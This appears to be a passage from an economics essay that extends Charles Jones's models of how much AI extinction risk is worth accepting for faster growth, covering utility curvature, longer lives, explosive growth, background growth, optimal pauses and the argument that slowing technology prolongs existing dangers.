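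In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on reducing the danger. In his main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, and spending could remove half of that risk. Even if only the people now alive are counted, the best policy is to spend about 16% of GDP on safety for ten years. The best amount varies widely with the inputs. When he draws them at random from plausible ranges, it averages 8% of GDP, but in a third of cases it is zero, because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it.

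The model also simplifies the timing of the gains by starting 10% growth on the day of adoption. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that "weak links", the essential tasks that machines cannot yet do, will delay the large gains until nearly all of them have been automated. The dangers may come sooner, because an attacker can do great harm by damaging a single link, such as the financial system. If the extinction risk still comes at adoption but growth stays at 2% for another 20 years before rising to 10%, the cut-off falls from 4.9% to 2.3% for γ = 2 and from 36% to 28% for logarithmic utility.

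### Longer lives

Jones stresses that planners with a γ of 2 or 3 accept much larger risks if the AI also lengthens lives. An AI that raised growth to 10% would probably also produce medical advances, and he supposes that it halves the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The effective discount rate with the AI then falls from 2% to 1.5%. With γ = 2, welfare with the AI becomes 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458, and the cut-off rises from 4.9% to 29%. With γ = 3, it rises from 1.9% to 26.5%. Extra years of life are not limited by the ceiling on utility as extra consumption is, and they are in the same units as the years that extinction would take away. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers a much larger gain in life expectancy. If an AI far more capable than people could raise remaining life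 expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would lengthen the expected lives of people now alive at any extinction risk below 97%.

Jones's result depends on what happens to births. His planner adds up the years everyone lives, so a lower death rate helps only by making the population larger. Jones shows that the population can grow this way even if the number of births doesn't. If the same number of people were born each year and each lived twice as long, the population would double, and a planner who did not discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50%. But if the birth rate fell as much as the death rate, population growth would not change, so the discount rate would stay at 2% and the cut-off at 4.9%, even though each person lived much longer.

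The value of a larger population is disputable. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a 2024 forum post, considers an AI that brings a singularity and raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk is 52% if welfare rises in proportion to the number of people, but 8% if additional people add much less to it.

### Extinction and separate deaths

Jones's planner, who adds up individual welfare, considers a 4.9% chance that everyone dies as bad as the certain death of 4.9% of humanity, or about 400 million people. As Jones puts it, "I don't care what kills me, I care about not dying." The objection is that extinction also destroys something that 400 million deaths would not.

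Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, which is the most obvious reason to think it worse than separate deaths. The formula already counts that loss, because births add people to the future population. It treats separate deaths as equal to the extinction risk only because it fixes the birth and death rates, so killing 4.9% of people today makes every later generation 4.9% smaller. In reality, the population would probably recover, which makes separate deaths less bad than the model implies but doesn't change the cut-off for extinction.

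The cut-off does change if the survival of humanity matters in itself. People may care that there is someone to carry on human knowledge, cultures and unfinished projects, in addition to caring about the welfare of each person. A planner who shared this view would give extinction a value below zero. If extinction is k times as bad as losing the welfare of a future without AI, the cut-off becomes

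p\* = [U(g_AI) − U(g0)] / [U(g_AI) + (k − 1) · U(g0)]

With k = 1, this is Jones's original cut-off. Higher values reduce it quickly.

| How bad extinction is | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The welfare lost and nothing more (k = 1) | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Twice as bad (k = 2) | 21% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Ten times as bad (k = 10) | 5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

At k = 10, even the near-logarithmic planner accepts only about as much risk as Jones's planner with γ = 2. Jones acknowledges that the objection could lower the cut-offs.

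It is hard to say what k should be, because the value of a year of life is estimated from what people pay to reduce their own risk of dying, and those payments don't measure how much they would mind the end of humanity. A commenter on the online post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* describes any extra penalty for extinction as a matter of opinion. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, expects that most people would refuse the chance to live to 1,000 if it came with even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse. Patients accept operations with a higher risk of death for far fewer extra years, so if he is right, k may be well above 1. But this is his guess about how people would answer, and they might also refuse because they do not want to live that long or do not believe the promise.

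## A higher level, faster growth or a singularity: three forms the benefit can take

Jones's second model assumes that successful AI permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. Of the many economists who expect something else, some predict a level jump, a single permanent rise in consumption after which growth returns to its old rate. Others think growth could keep speeding up until it ends in a singularity, when consumption becomes infinite. The cut-off risk p\* depends on which form the benefit takes, though much less with γ = 2 than with logarithmic utility.

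### Level jumps and weak links

The case for a level jump rests on the weak links that Jones expects to delay the large gains from AI. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model how much these weak links limit output, which depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. This measures how easily plentiful tasks can replace scarce ones. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite even when machines do most tasks at no cost.

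Suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at a set of tasks that now account for a share s of GDP. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so with σ = 0.5 infinite software would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti take s to be one-third for all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. With σ = 0.3, their preferred value, infinite cognitive work would multiply output by 1.5^(0.3/0.7), a gain of 19%. The result is sensitive to σ, with output rising by half at 0.5 and more than tripling at 0.75.

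Computers are the main evidence for a low σ. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's comparison that a desktop machine has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. If computing could easily replace other inputs, spending on it should have come to dominate the economy as its price collapsed, yet information technology still earns only a few per cent of GDP. This is good evidence about machines that do part of a job while people do the rest, but weaker evidence about machines that can do nearly all of it.

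Forecasts for the next decade are lower still. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel that estimates 0.7 points. Over ten years, those rates would raise productivity by roughly 1% and 7%. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point out that the low forecasts cover only models about as capable as GPT-4, which is now well out of date.

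A level jump can be large. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and could never do the other 5%, output would rise about 3.6-fold with σ = 0.3. But growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year, below the economy's old growth rate.

### Permanently faster growth

Growth can stay permanently higher if machines do every task, including building more machines. Suppose each $100 of capital produces $50 of output a year, people invest 30% of that output, and 5% of the capital wears out. Each $100 of capital then gains $15 and loses $5, so capital and output both grow 10% a year, and no shortage of workers slows them down. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the growth literature, conclude that fully automating production would by itself greatly raise the growth rate, and that automating research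 would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it.

Partial automation can also raise growth if there are no weak links. In a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) describes a 1998 model by Zeira in which σ = 1 and machines do a share α of all tasks. Growth in output per person is g_A/(1 − α), where g_A is the rate of other technical progress. If machines do a third of the tasks and growth is 2%, raising their share to 87% would raise growth to 10%. Jones objects that machines took over many tasks during the twentieth century, yet growth stayed at 2%.

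With weak links, automation raises growth only while it continues. As machines take over research tasks, scientists concentrate on the ones that remain, so the same number of people produce more ideas. Faster automation would therefore mean faster growth. With Jones and Tonetti's values for σ and for how quickly ideas become harder to find, machines would have to take over about 17% of the remaining human research tasks every year to raise growth from 2% to 10%. After 50 years, people would be doing less than a thousandth of the research tasks they do now.

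Constant 10% growth is therefore an awkward middle case. Growth eventually falls back if people keep some essential tasks permanently, and it keeps rising if machines do everything and continue to improve. The constant rate in Jones's gamble is best read as a convenient stand-in for a long boom.

### Growth that explodes

Whether growth accelerates depends on how much existing technology helps people and machines improve it further. Suppose a 1% higher level of technology raises the yearly amount of new technology by ε%. If ε is below 1, growth slows unless society keeps adding researchers. If ε is 1, growth is steady, and if it is above 1, growth accelerates. With ε = 2 and initial growth of 10% a year, technology first doubles after five years, then again after two and a half years, then again after fifteen months, and becomes infinite ten years from the start. With ε = 1.1 and the same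 initial growth, reaching infinity takes a hundred years, so an explosion that is certain in theory can still be far off.

In most industries ε is well below 1, because each discovery makes the next one harder. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops that could offset this. In the first, research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps to design better chips, which then run more software. In the second, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of the tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

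Other models produce a singularity through a different mechanism. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn to do more tasks as data accumulates. Although extra data brings diminishing returns, output becomes infinite in finite time once people also invest in more capital.

The feedback loops do not yet seem strong enough for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that this would happen if each one-point rise in a standard index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough figure for the period since coding agents appeared is 9% and has been rising, though they stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. They also warn that AI might improve faster at AI research than at the broader range of work that makes people richer.

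Jones and Tonetti accept that growth could explode, but expect it to take decades. They fitted a model to American data since 1950, with weak links in the production of both goods and ideas, and used it to project future growth. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% above their old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. (An update that Jones presented in May 2026 raises the 2040 figure to 13%.) Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. This scenario may overstate growth in its early years, since it starts at 4.2%, about twice the actual rate.

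Models with much the same ingredients give answers as different as six years and more than thirty. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divide largely to weak links. Davidson and colleagues find, however, that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds a similar condition for research that still needs some human work. The long-run outcome depends on whether the human share of the tasks shrinks fast enough and on how fast effective computing power grows.

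So the dispute is mostly about how soon machines will take over the last human tasks. The six-year simulation assumes that machines have already taken over those tasks in software research, while Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from the pace of the past 70 years, which they measured partly by asking ChatGPT when particular tasks were automated. That pace already looks like an underestimate for AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, and predicts that it will do most of their research and development within a few years. The historical pace may still be a fair guide for nursing or electrical work, which people's consumption also depends on.

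### The same gamble with different prizes

To see how much the form of the benefit matters, take the one-off gamble again, with an effective discount rate of 2% and background growth of 2%. With γ = 2, refusing the AI is worth 325 units of welfare per person, a shortfall of 25 from the 350 at the utility ceiling. A jump that multiplies consumption by k, followed by 2% growth as before, divides the shortfall by k. Doubling consumption cuts it to 12.5, so welfare with the AI is 337.5 and

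p\* = 1 − 325/337.5 = 3.7%

With logarithmic utility, the jump adds log k to utility in every future year, which is worth log k/0.02, or 50 × log k. A doubling adds 34.7 to the 350 that people would have without the AI, so the cut-off is 9%.

| What the AI delivers | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption 19% higher | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Consumption doubled | 9% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
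| Consumption multiplied by ten | 25% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| 10% growth forever | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Immediate singularity | 100% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

The top row uses Jones and Tonetti's figure for infinite productivity in all cognitive work. If they are right about the bottlenecks and the gain goes no further, even the logarithmic planner should refuse a 3% risk of extinction. The highest risks the planners would accept differ by a factor of only three in that row, but by almost forty for a singularity.

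With γ = 2, permanent 10% growth is worth exactly as much as a one-time tripling of consumption. It reduces the shortfall from 25 to 8.3, a third of its original size, and so does tripling consumption today. For any γ above 1, the equivalent jump k satisfies

k^(γ−1) = (r + (γ−1)·g_AI) / (r + (γ−1)·g0)

where g_AI is growth with the AI. With γ = 2 the right-hand side is 0.12/0.04 = 3. With γ = 3 it is 0.22/0.06, or 3.67, and k is the square root of that, 1.91. A planner with γ = 3 would therefore slightly prefer doubling consumption once to having it grow at 10% forever. For the logarithmic planner, 10% growth adds 200 units of welfare, and matching that takes log k = 4, a 55-fold jump. (The first model also produced a 55-fold rise, but the match is a coincidence of the chosen numbers.)

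How soon the gains arrive matters a lot to the cautious planners. With γ = 2 or 3, they prefer a tenfold jump in consumption to growth of 10% a year, even though people with the faster growth would after 29 years overtake those who received the jump, and would stay richer forever. By then, extra consumption would hardly add to anyone's welfare. Doubling consumption would give the γ = 2 planner more than half the benefit a singularity could offer. If AI can at least double consumption soon, that planner has much less reason than the logarithmic one to care whether Davidson and colleagues or Jones and Tonetti are right about explosive growth.

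### Why infinite consumption justifies so little risk

Jones derives a formula for the immediate singularity that explains the low figures in the bottom row. With γ above 1, everyone moves to the utility ceiling ū at once and stays there, so welfare with the AI is ū/r. Refusing the AI gives the same amount minus the shortfall, which is 1/(γ−1) divided by r + (γ−1)g0. The cut-off is the shortfall as a share of ū/r. Since fitting the value of a year of life today, v, requires ū = v + 1/(γ−1), this works out as

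p\* = [1 / (1 + (γ−1)·v)] × [1 / (1 + (γ−1)·g0/r)]

The left-hand bracket measures how far people's welfare is below its ceiling today. With γ = 2 and v = 6, a year of life now gives 6 units of welfare out of a possible 7, so the gap is one-seventh of the ceiling, or 14.3%. If incomes would never grow without the AI, the cut-off would be 14.3%.

The right-hand bracket allows for ordinary growth, which would close much of the gap anyway. At 2% growth and a 2% discount rate, the bracket equals one-half, so half of today's gap would remain without the AI, averaged over the whole discounted future. The cut-off is therefore half of 14.3%, or 7.1%. With γ = 3, people are already within one-thirteenth of the ceiling, and ordinary growth leaves only a third of that gap, so the cut-off is 1/39, the 2.6% that Jones reports.

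A planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less risk here, whereas in Jones's first model the discount rate cancelled out. At a discount rate of 1%, the γ = 2 cut-off falls to 4.8%, and it approaches zero as the discount rate does. Ordinary growth would bring people close to the ceiling for almost all of a very long future, so the singularity would improve only the early part, while extinction would destroy all of it.

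Longer lives still matter far more than wealth. If the AI also halves the death rate, moving from 10% growth to an immediate singularity raises the γ = 2 cut-off only from 29% to 30.4%. A very low discount rate then has the opposite effect. In one of Jones's examples, the effective discount rate is 0.55% without the AI and 0.05% with it, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 91%. This result again assumes that births continue at the same rate while deaths fall.

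Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption gives infinite welfare, and any chance of it outweighs everything else. The planner would therefore accept a 99.9% risk of extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists use γ above 1.

The result also depends on consumption becoming infinite. If the boom stopped after multiplying consumption by a million, the logarithmic cut-off would be 66%, and after a billion it would be 75%. A cut-off of 99% would require multiplying consumption by about 10^301. A limit set by land, energy or raw materials would rule out the most extreme answers, but hardly anyone would knowingly accept even a 66% risk of extinction.

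### A singularity that comes later

In Jones's formula, the singularity arrives on the day of adoption. If people instead take the whole extinction risk now but the singularity comes D years later, with consumption growing at 2% until then, the gain of 25 units for γ = 2 is multiplied by e^(−0.04D). The 0.04 is the sum of the 2% discount rate and the 2% rate at which growth narrows the gap to the utility ceiling.

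| Years until the singularity | Cut-off, γ = 2 | Cut-off, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 0.2% |

Waiting twenty years for infinite consumption more than halves the risk that a planner with γ = 2 will accept. For this planner, infinite consumption in ten years is worth about the same as 10% growth starting today. With logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk stays at 100% however long the wait, because an infinite gain is still infinite after discounting.

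The dispute over bottlenecks does affect the cautious planners through timing. With γ = 2, a singularity after six years, as in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, would give a cut-off of 5.7%, while one in 2060, about 34 years away, would give 1.9%. Both figures are somewhat too low, because growth in these simulations speeds up well before the singularity.

### Could AI raise the ceiling itself?

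All these results assume a fixed utility ceiling. In his 2025 talk, Jones explains diminishing returns by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV or a third iPhone. This is persuasive about extra copies of things people already have, but Trammell's objection to a fixed ceiling was about new goods, and AI might also create new kinds of experience.

A small rise in the ceiling on utility, ū, would make a large difference. With γ = 2, raising ū from 7 to 7.5 without speeding up growth adds half a unit of welfare to every future year, which is worth 25 units at a 2% discount rate. An immediate singularity under the old ceiling, which would give people an infinite supply of everything they can buy now, is also worth 25 units. If AI delivered 10% growth, the cut-off for acceptable extinction risk would be 4.9% with the old ceiling, 13.7% with a ceiling a tenth higher, and 53% with a ceiling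 twice as high.

There are three reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Statisticians already try to count new and better products when they measure consumption, so part of the benefit is in the growth rate, and adding it to the ceiling too would count it twice. People would also keep inventing things without advanced AI. If the same 10% rise in the ceiling would have come anyway after 50 years, the 13.7% cut-off drops to 10.3%. Finally, we can't infer from what Americans pay for safety how good life could become with goods that don't exist yet. But the ceiling of 7 is also an extrapolation, so this uncertainty isn't a reason to keep it fixed.

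AI could also make life worse in ways that consumption does not capture. O'Neill and colleagues recall John Maynard Keynes's worry in 1930 that mankind, freed from scarcity, would be "deprived of its traditional purpose". Jones is more hopeful and expects people to keep valuing art, music and sport that involve other people. With γ = 2, a loss of purpose that lowered the ceiling from 7 to 6.5 would cancel the entire value of an immediate singularity, leaving the planner no reason to accept any extinction risk for it.

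## Growth without AI, and waiting for safer AI

In Jones's first model, the planner gets no growth except from the AI. In reality, people who switched off a dangerous AI would keep inventing things and getting richer, only more slowly, and they could use the time to make the AI safer. Houlden's extension of the model allows for both. Consumption grows at 2% a year whenever the AI is off, extinction risk accumulates each year it is on, and the planner can delay switching it on.

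In Houlden's near-logarithmic case, with 10% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, background growth shortens the planner's use of the AI from 37 years to 15 and cuts the total chance of extinction from 31% to 14%. In another of his cases, background growth leads the planner to never use the AI at all, rather than use it for a while.

### The stopping rule with background growth

Let V(c) be the total welfare people can expect if they stop now, at consumption c, and grow at the background rate g0 from then on. Running the AI for one more year brings a chance δ of losing all of V(c). In return, consumption ends the year higher by g − g0 than it would have been, since people would have had the growth of g0 anyway. That lead is permanent, and V′(c) measures what each extra unit of it is worth. The planner should keep going as long as

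(g − g0)·c·V′(c) > δ·V(c)

When g0 is zero, this reduces to Jones's rule. With logarithmic utility and an effective discount rate r, V(c) is (ū + log c)/r + g0/r², and the planner stops when

v(c\*) = (g − g0)/δ − g0/r

Here v is again the value of a year of life. With 10% growth, a 1% annual risk and a 2% discount rate, the right-hand side is 8 − 1 = 7, compared with 10 under Jones's rule. v starts at 6 and rises one-for-one with log c, so the planner stops after 10 years instead of 40. This reduces the total risk from 33% to 9.5%.

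Background growth weakens the case for AI in two ways. The AI now adds 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10, which by itself would cut the running time to 20 years. The future that extinction would destroy is also richer and so worth more, which halves the time again.

With background growth, a planner with γ = 2 never starts using AI. Without background growth, stopping today is worth 300 units of welfare, so a year of AI at a 1% risk of extinction brings an expected loss of 1% × 300 = 3 units and a gain of 5. Background growth raises the value of stopping to 325 units and the expected loss to 3.25. It also lowers the gain to 2, mostly because the people who would enjoy the extra consumption will be rich anyway.

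| Curvature | Years of use and total risk, no background growth | Years of use and total risk, 2% background growth | Highest annual risk at which the planner starts, 2% background growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 years, 33% | 10 years, 9.5% | 1.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 years, 4.4% | never starts | 0.6% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 years, 2.4% | never starts | 0.4% |

Without background growth, all three planners would start using the AI at any annual risk below about 1.7%, and curvature affects only how long they continue. With background growth, curvature also affects whether they start. At the roughly 1% annual risk implied by Hubinger's estimate, only the logarithmic planner would use the AI. At the median expert's rate of roughly 0.14% a year, a planner with γ = 2 would use it for 14 years and accept a total risk of 2%. The highest total risk this planner would accept, whatever the annual risk,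 is 2.1%, compared with 5.4% without background growth.

The discount rate, which cancelled out in Jones's version, matters again. With background growth, the welfare at stake is larger in later years, while a given percentage rise in consumption adds no more to logarithmic utility then than it does now. A planner who cares more about later years therefore fears extinction more. At a discount rate of 5% the logarithmic planner runs the AI for 16 years, and at 1% there is no gain from starting. (With γ = 1.01, a 5% rate gives Houlden's 15 years.)

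Very fast growth makes the background rate less important, as Houlden also finds. If the AI brings 30% growth, the logarithmic planner's running time falls only from 80 years to 70. The γ = 2 planner does start the AI in this case, but stops it after 2.4 years instead of 5.

The 2% figure is extrapolated from the past 150 years, and growth could slow if new ideas keep getting harder to find. If growth without AI were 1%, the logarithmic planner would run the 10%-growth AI for 25 years, while the γ = 2 planner would still refuse it, though only just. At 0.5%, the γ = 2 planner would run it for a little under two years.

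### A six-month pause

Houlden next supposes that safety researchers use a six-month delay to reduce the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The economy grows at 2% during the delay and at 30% once the AI is running.

The pause always makes the planner willing to run the AI for longer afterwards, because each year of use is safer, but it also postpones the growth. According to Houlden, the pause raises welfare only if curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause removes a full tenth of the risk. The largest gain is 3.27% of the discounted value of the future. In the other cases, the pause causes losses of around 0.4%.

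The losses at higher curvature are hard to reproduce. With γ = 2 and a 2% discount rate, the planner is cautious and would run the AI for only 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2.4%. This raises welfare by only 3.9 units, from the 325 available without the AI. Delaying such a small gain by six months lowers welfare by less than 0.2 units, while removing a tenth of the extinction risk raises it by about 0.8. The pause should therefore raise welfare by about 0.2%, and the same happens at a discount rate of 5%.

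Houlden also let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the annual risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In August 2025 he added a note that the code behind these results was faulty and had settled on choices that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is best in more cases than the 2024 post reported.

### How long to wait before a one-off gamble

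Waiting is easiest to analyse in Jones's second model, where all the risk comes at adoption. The planner with γ = 2 would accept a risk of up to 4.9% to raise growth from 2% to 10%. Suppose the risk today is 5%, just above this limit, but safety research halves it every five years. Consumption grows at 2% until adoption and at 10% afterwards.

| Years of waiting | Extinction risk at adoption | Expected welfare (never adopting = 325) |
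|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 324.6 |
| 1 | 4.4% | 326.4 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 330.9 |
| 12 | 0.9% | 332.8 |
| 20 | 0.3% | 331.8 |
| 30 | 0.1% | 329.9 |

The risk drops below the cut-off within three months, but the best date to adopt is about 12 years away, when the risk is just under 1%. This is because a risk below the cut-off only makes adopting better than never adopting. If the planner can wait, adopting today must also be better than adopting next year, which is a much stricter condition.

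Each year of delay reduces the gain from AI by about 4%. Half of this comes from discounting and half from ordinary growth, which brings people closer to the utility ceiling without AI. A year's delay also reduces the expected loss from extinction by about 16%, of which 14 points come from safety research and 2 from discounting. At the cut-off, where the gain and the expected loss are equal, waiting therefore removes much more loss than gain. Waiting stops being worthwhile when 4% of the gain equals 16% of the expected loss, which happens when the expected loss is a quarter of the gain.

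More generally, if the risk falls at a yearly rate k, the planner should adopt when the risk has come down to about

p = p\* × (r + (γ−1)·g0)/(r + k)

The cut-off p\* in this formula falls over time because people who are already richer have less to gain. After 12 years of ordinary growth, it has fallen from 4.9% to 3.8%. If safety research took 20 years to halve the risk, the planner would wait 23 years and adopt AI at a risk of 2.3%. If halving the risk took more than about 35 years, the cut-off would fall faster than the risk and the planner would never adopt.

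While safety is improving quickly, a planner's cut-off is a poor guide to the risk worth taking. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and halves every five years. Even the logarithmic planner, whose cut-off is 36%, does best by waiting almost 11 years, until the risk is about 4.5%, although it would rather adopt immediately than never. The γ = 2 planner waits 23 or 24 years, until the risk is below 0.8%, which is also far below its cut-off.

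The wait is much shorter if AI also lengthens lives. In the original example with γ = 2 and a 5% risk, an AI that also halved the ordinary death rate, with births unchanged, would be worth adopting after about a year and a half, when the risk had fallen to 4.1%. People who die during the wait would miss the longer lives, and each year without the AI is a larger sacrifice. As before, this result depends on counting the larger population as a benefit.

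### Whether waiting makes AI safer

In these examples, the risk falls because of researchers' work, not because time passes, and Houlden acknowledges that a pause without investment in safety is unlikely to achieve much. Spending more on safety could also replace some of the waiting. In the main example of Jones's March 2025 paper on safety spending, the recommended 16% of GDP a year for ten years cuts the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%. This recommendation seems inconsistent with his own inputs. The spending comes to about $134,000 per person, while cutting each person's chance of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The formula appears to measure spending in ten-year units and the value of life in one-year units. With the same units for both, the baseline planner would spend nothing, and spending would become worthwhile at a total risk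 of about 2.4%. That is still less than half the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, so anyone who believes that median still has reason to spend.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger AI and making AI safer. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control, which need not mean extinction. At full speed, the laboratory takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that dominates the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Both numbers are judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

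A regulator in this model wants to cap the monthly risk without delaying any stage of development by more than a year, so that a rival cannot take the lead. One way to do both is to put all computing power into safety research first and then follow the original development path. Because the supply of computing power quadruples every year, a laboratory that starts a year late can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves the rest for safety research or customers. At Gan's central estimate of how productive safety research is, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss to customers starts with seven and a half months of safety work. Customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services.

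The result depends on that productivity, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that devotes everything to safety halves the danger every 2.9 months, compared with five years in the waiting example. But if the true productivity is less than 57% of the central estimate, no plan can satisfy both the risk cap and the one-year limit, so the regulator has to accept either more danger or a longer delay.

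### When slowing down adds to the danger

All these calculations treat the time before adoption as safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it may not be, because existing technologies such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases could destroy civilisation whether or not anyone builds more powerful AI. A society that stops developing remains exposed to these dangers indefinitely.

In their simplest model, the total risk is the annual risk at each level of technology, A, multiplied by the time spent at that level and added up:

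total risk = ∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA

If one stage of technology carries an annual risk of 0.5% and lasts 20 years, it contributes 10% to this sum. Moving through the stage twice as fast halves its contribution. Staying at that stage forever makes catastrophe eventually certain, because a constant annual risk makes the sum grow without limit.

In this model, faster technological progress cannot reduce the chance of long-run survival. If technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed. If it eventually does, faster progress brings safety sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The annual risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

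They also give a reason to expect that technology will eventually become safer. As people get richer, they give up a growing share of their potential consumption for safety, so the annual risk first rises and then falls. This requires γ above 1. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the planner's safety effort grows too slowly and catastrophe is certain in the long run. A high γ therefore makes continued growth survivable in this model, whereas it makes planners in Jones's models stop early.

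Faster growth can have a modest effect on the chance of survival. In one simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5 and growth at 2%. They set today's annual risk at about 0.1% to match a much-cited figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. Humanity's chance of long-run survival in this simulation is about 65%, and jumping ahead by ten years raises it by 0.7 percentage points.

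An existing danger of this size would still raise the cut-off in Jones's gamble considerably if the AI removed it. With γ = 2, an annual background risk of 0.1% reduces the value of life without the AI from 325 to 309. If successful AI ended that risk, the cut-off would rise from 4.9% to 9.6%. If the risk continued with or without the AI, the cut-off would rise only to 5.0%. The argument from other dangers therefore depends on the AI reducing them.

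Waiting can still be right even if adopting the AI would end an existing danger. Suppose again that the AI carries a 5% risk that halves every five years, and that the existing danger is 0.1% a year. The best wait then falls from 12 years to 8, when the AI's risk is 1.7%. Immediate adoption is best only if the existing danger exceeds about 0.6% a year.

The case for speed is even weaker if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. A laboratory takes a risk each time it trains a more capable AI, however long it waited beforehand. Gan includes both kinds of danger. Slowing down exposes people to existing models for more months, but doesn't change the danger of each new step unless safety research improves in the meantime.

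In Jones's models, the only danger comes from taking new technological steps. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that speed then makes no difference to the total risk taken on the way to a given level of technology, because going twice as fast doubles the annual risk but halves the time. Going faster is safer if the annual risk less than doubles, and more dangerous if it more than doubles, perhaps because people have less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next. Stopping differs from slowing down because a society that stops never takes the later steps. Where new steps are the only danger, stopping is the safest choice, so the argument about speed doesn't affect the planner's decision to stop in Jones's first model.

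In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may well be high. A positive rate can still be slower than the current one, so the new version doesn't show that people should express caution by steering and not by braking, which is how a business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), reads it.

Suppose that a stretch of development takes 20 years at normal speed, that existing dangers add 0.1% risk a year, and that the new steps carry a total risk of 8%, which falls in proportion to speed. At normal speed, the combined risk is about 10%. At half speed it is 8%, because the risk from existing dangers doubles to 4% while the risk from new steps halves to 4%. At quarter speed the total is back to 10%, and at a tenth of normal speed it is about 21%, so in this example slowing down reduces the total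 risk only up to a point.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that all technologies speed up or slow down together. But vaccine research and disease monitoring could continue during a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, though perhaps with less help from AI. And if AI speeds up but the institutions that keep it safe don't, the total risk can rise. In one of their examples, speeding up only the dangerous technology reduces the chance of long-run survival from a positive number to zero.

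They also do not argue against restricting a technology that already exists. In their model, a planner with access to a dangerous technology often gives up much of the consumption it could provide, and this restraint is a large part of what makes rich societies safe. They acknowledge that governments may be much less careful than the planner, and that slower development could be safer if policy failures are severe and lasting enough.

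## Adoption while society learns how dangerous AI is

In the waiting examples above, the planner knew how dangerous the AI was and how fast the danger was falling. In reality nobody knows either, and part of the case for delay is that people might find out. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) models adoption under this uncertainty. The disaster in their model is a lasting loss of output, caused for example by disinformation or cyberattacks, rather than extinction, so their results need some adapting before they apply to Jones's problem.

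### A disaster that may never come

In this model, each of the economy's many sectors can use an old technology or a new one. The old technology's productivity, Q_O, grows at the background rate g0, and the new technology's, Q_N, grows at a faster rate g. The planner maximises the discounted sum of output and, unlike Jones's planners, values an extra dollar equally at every level of income.

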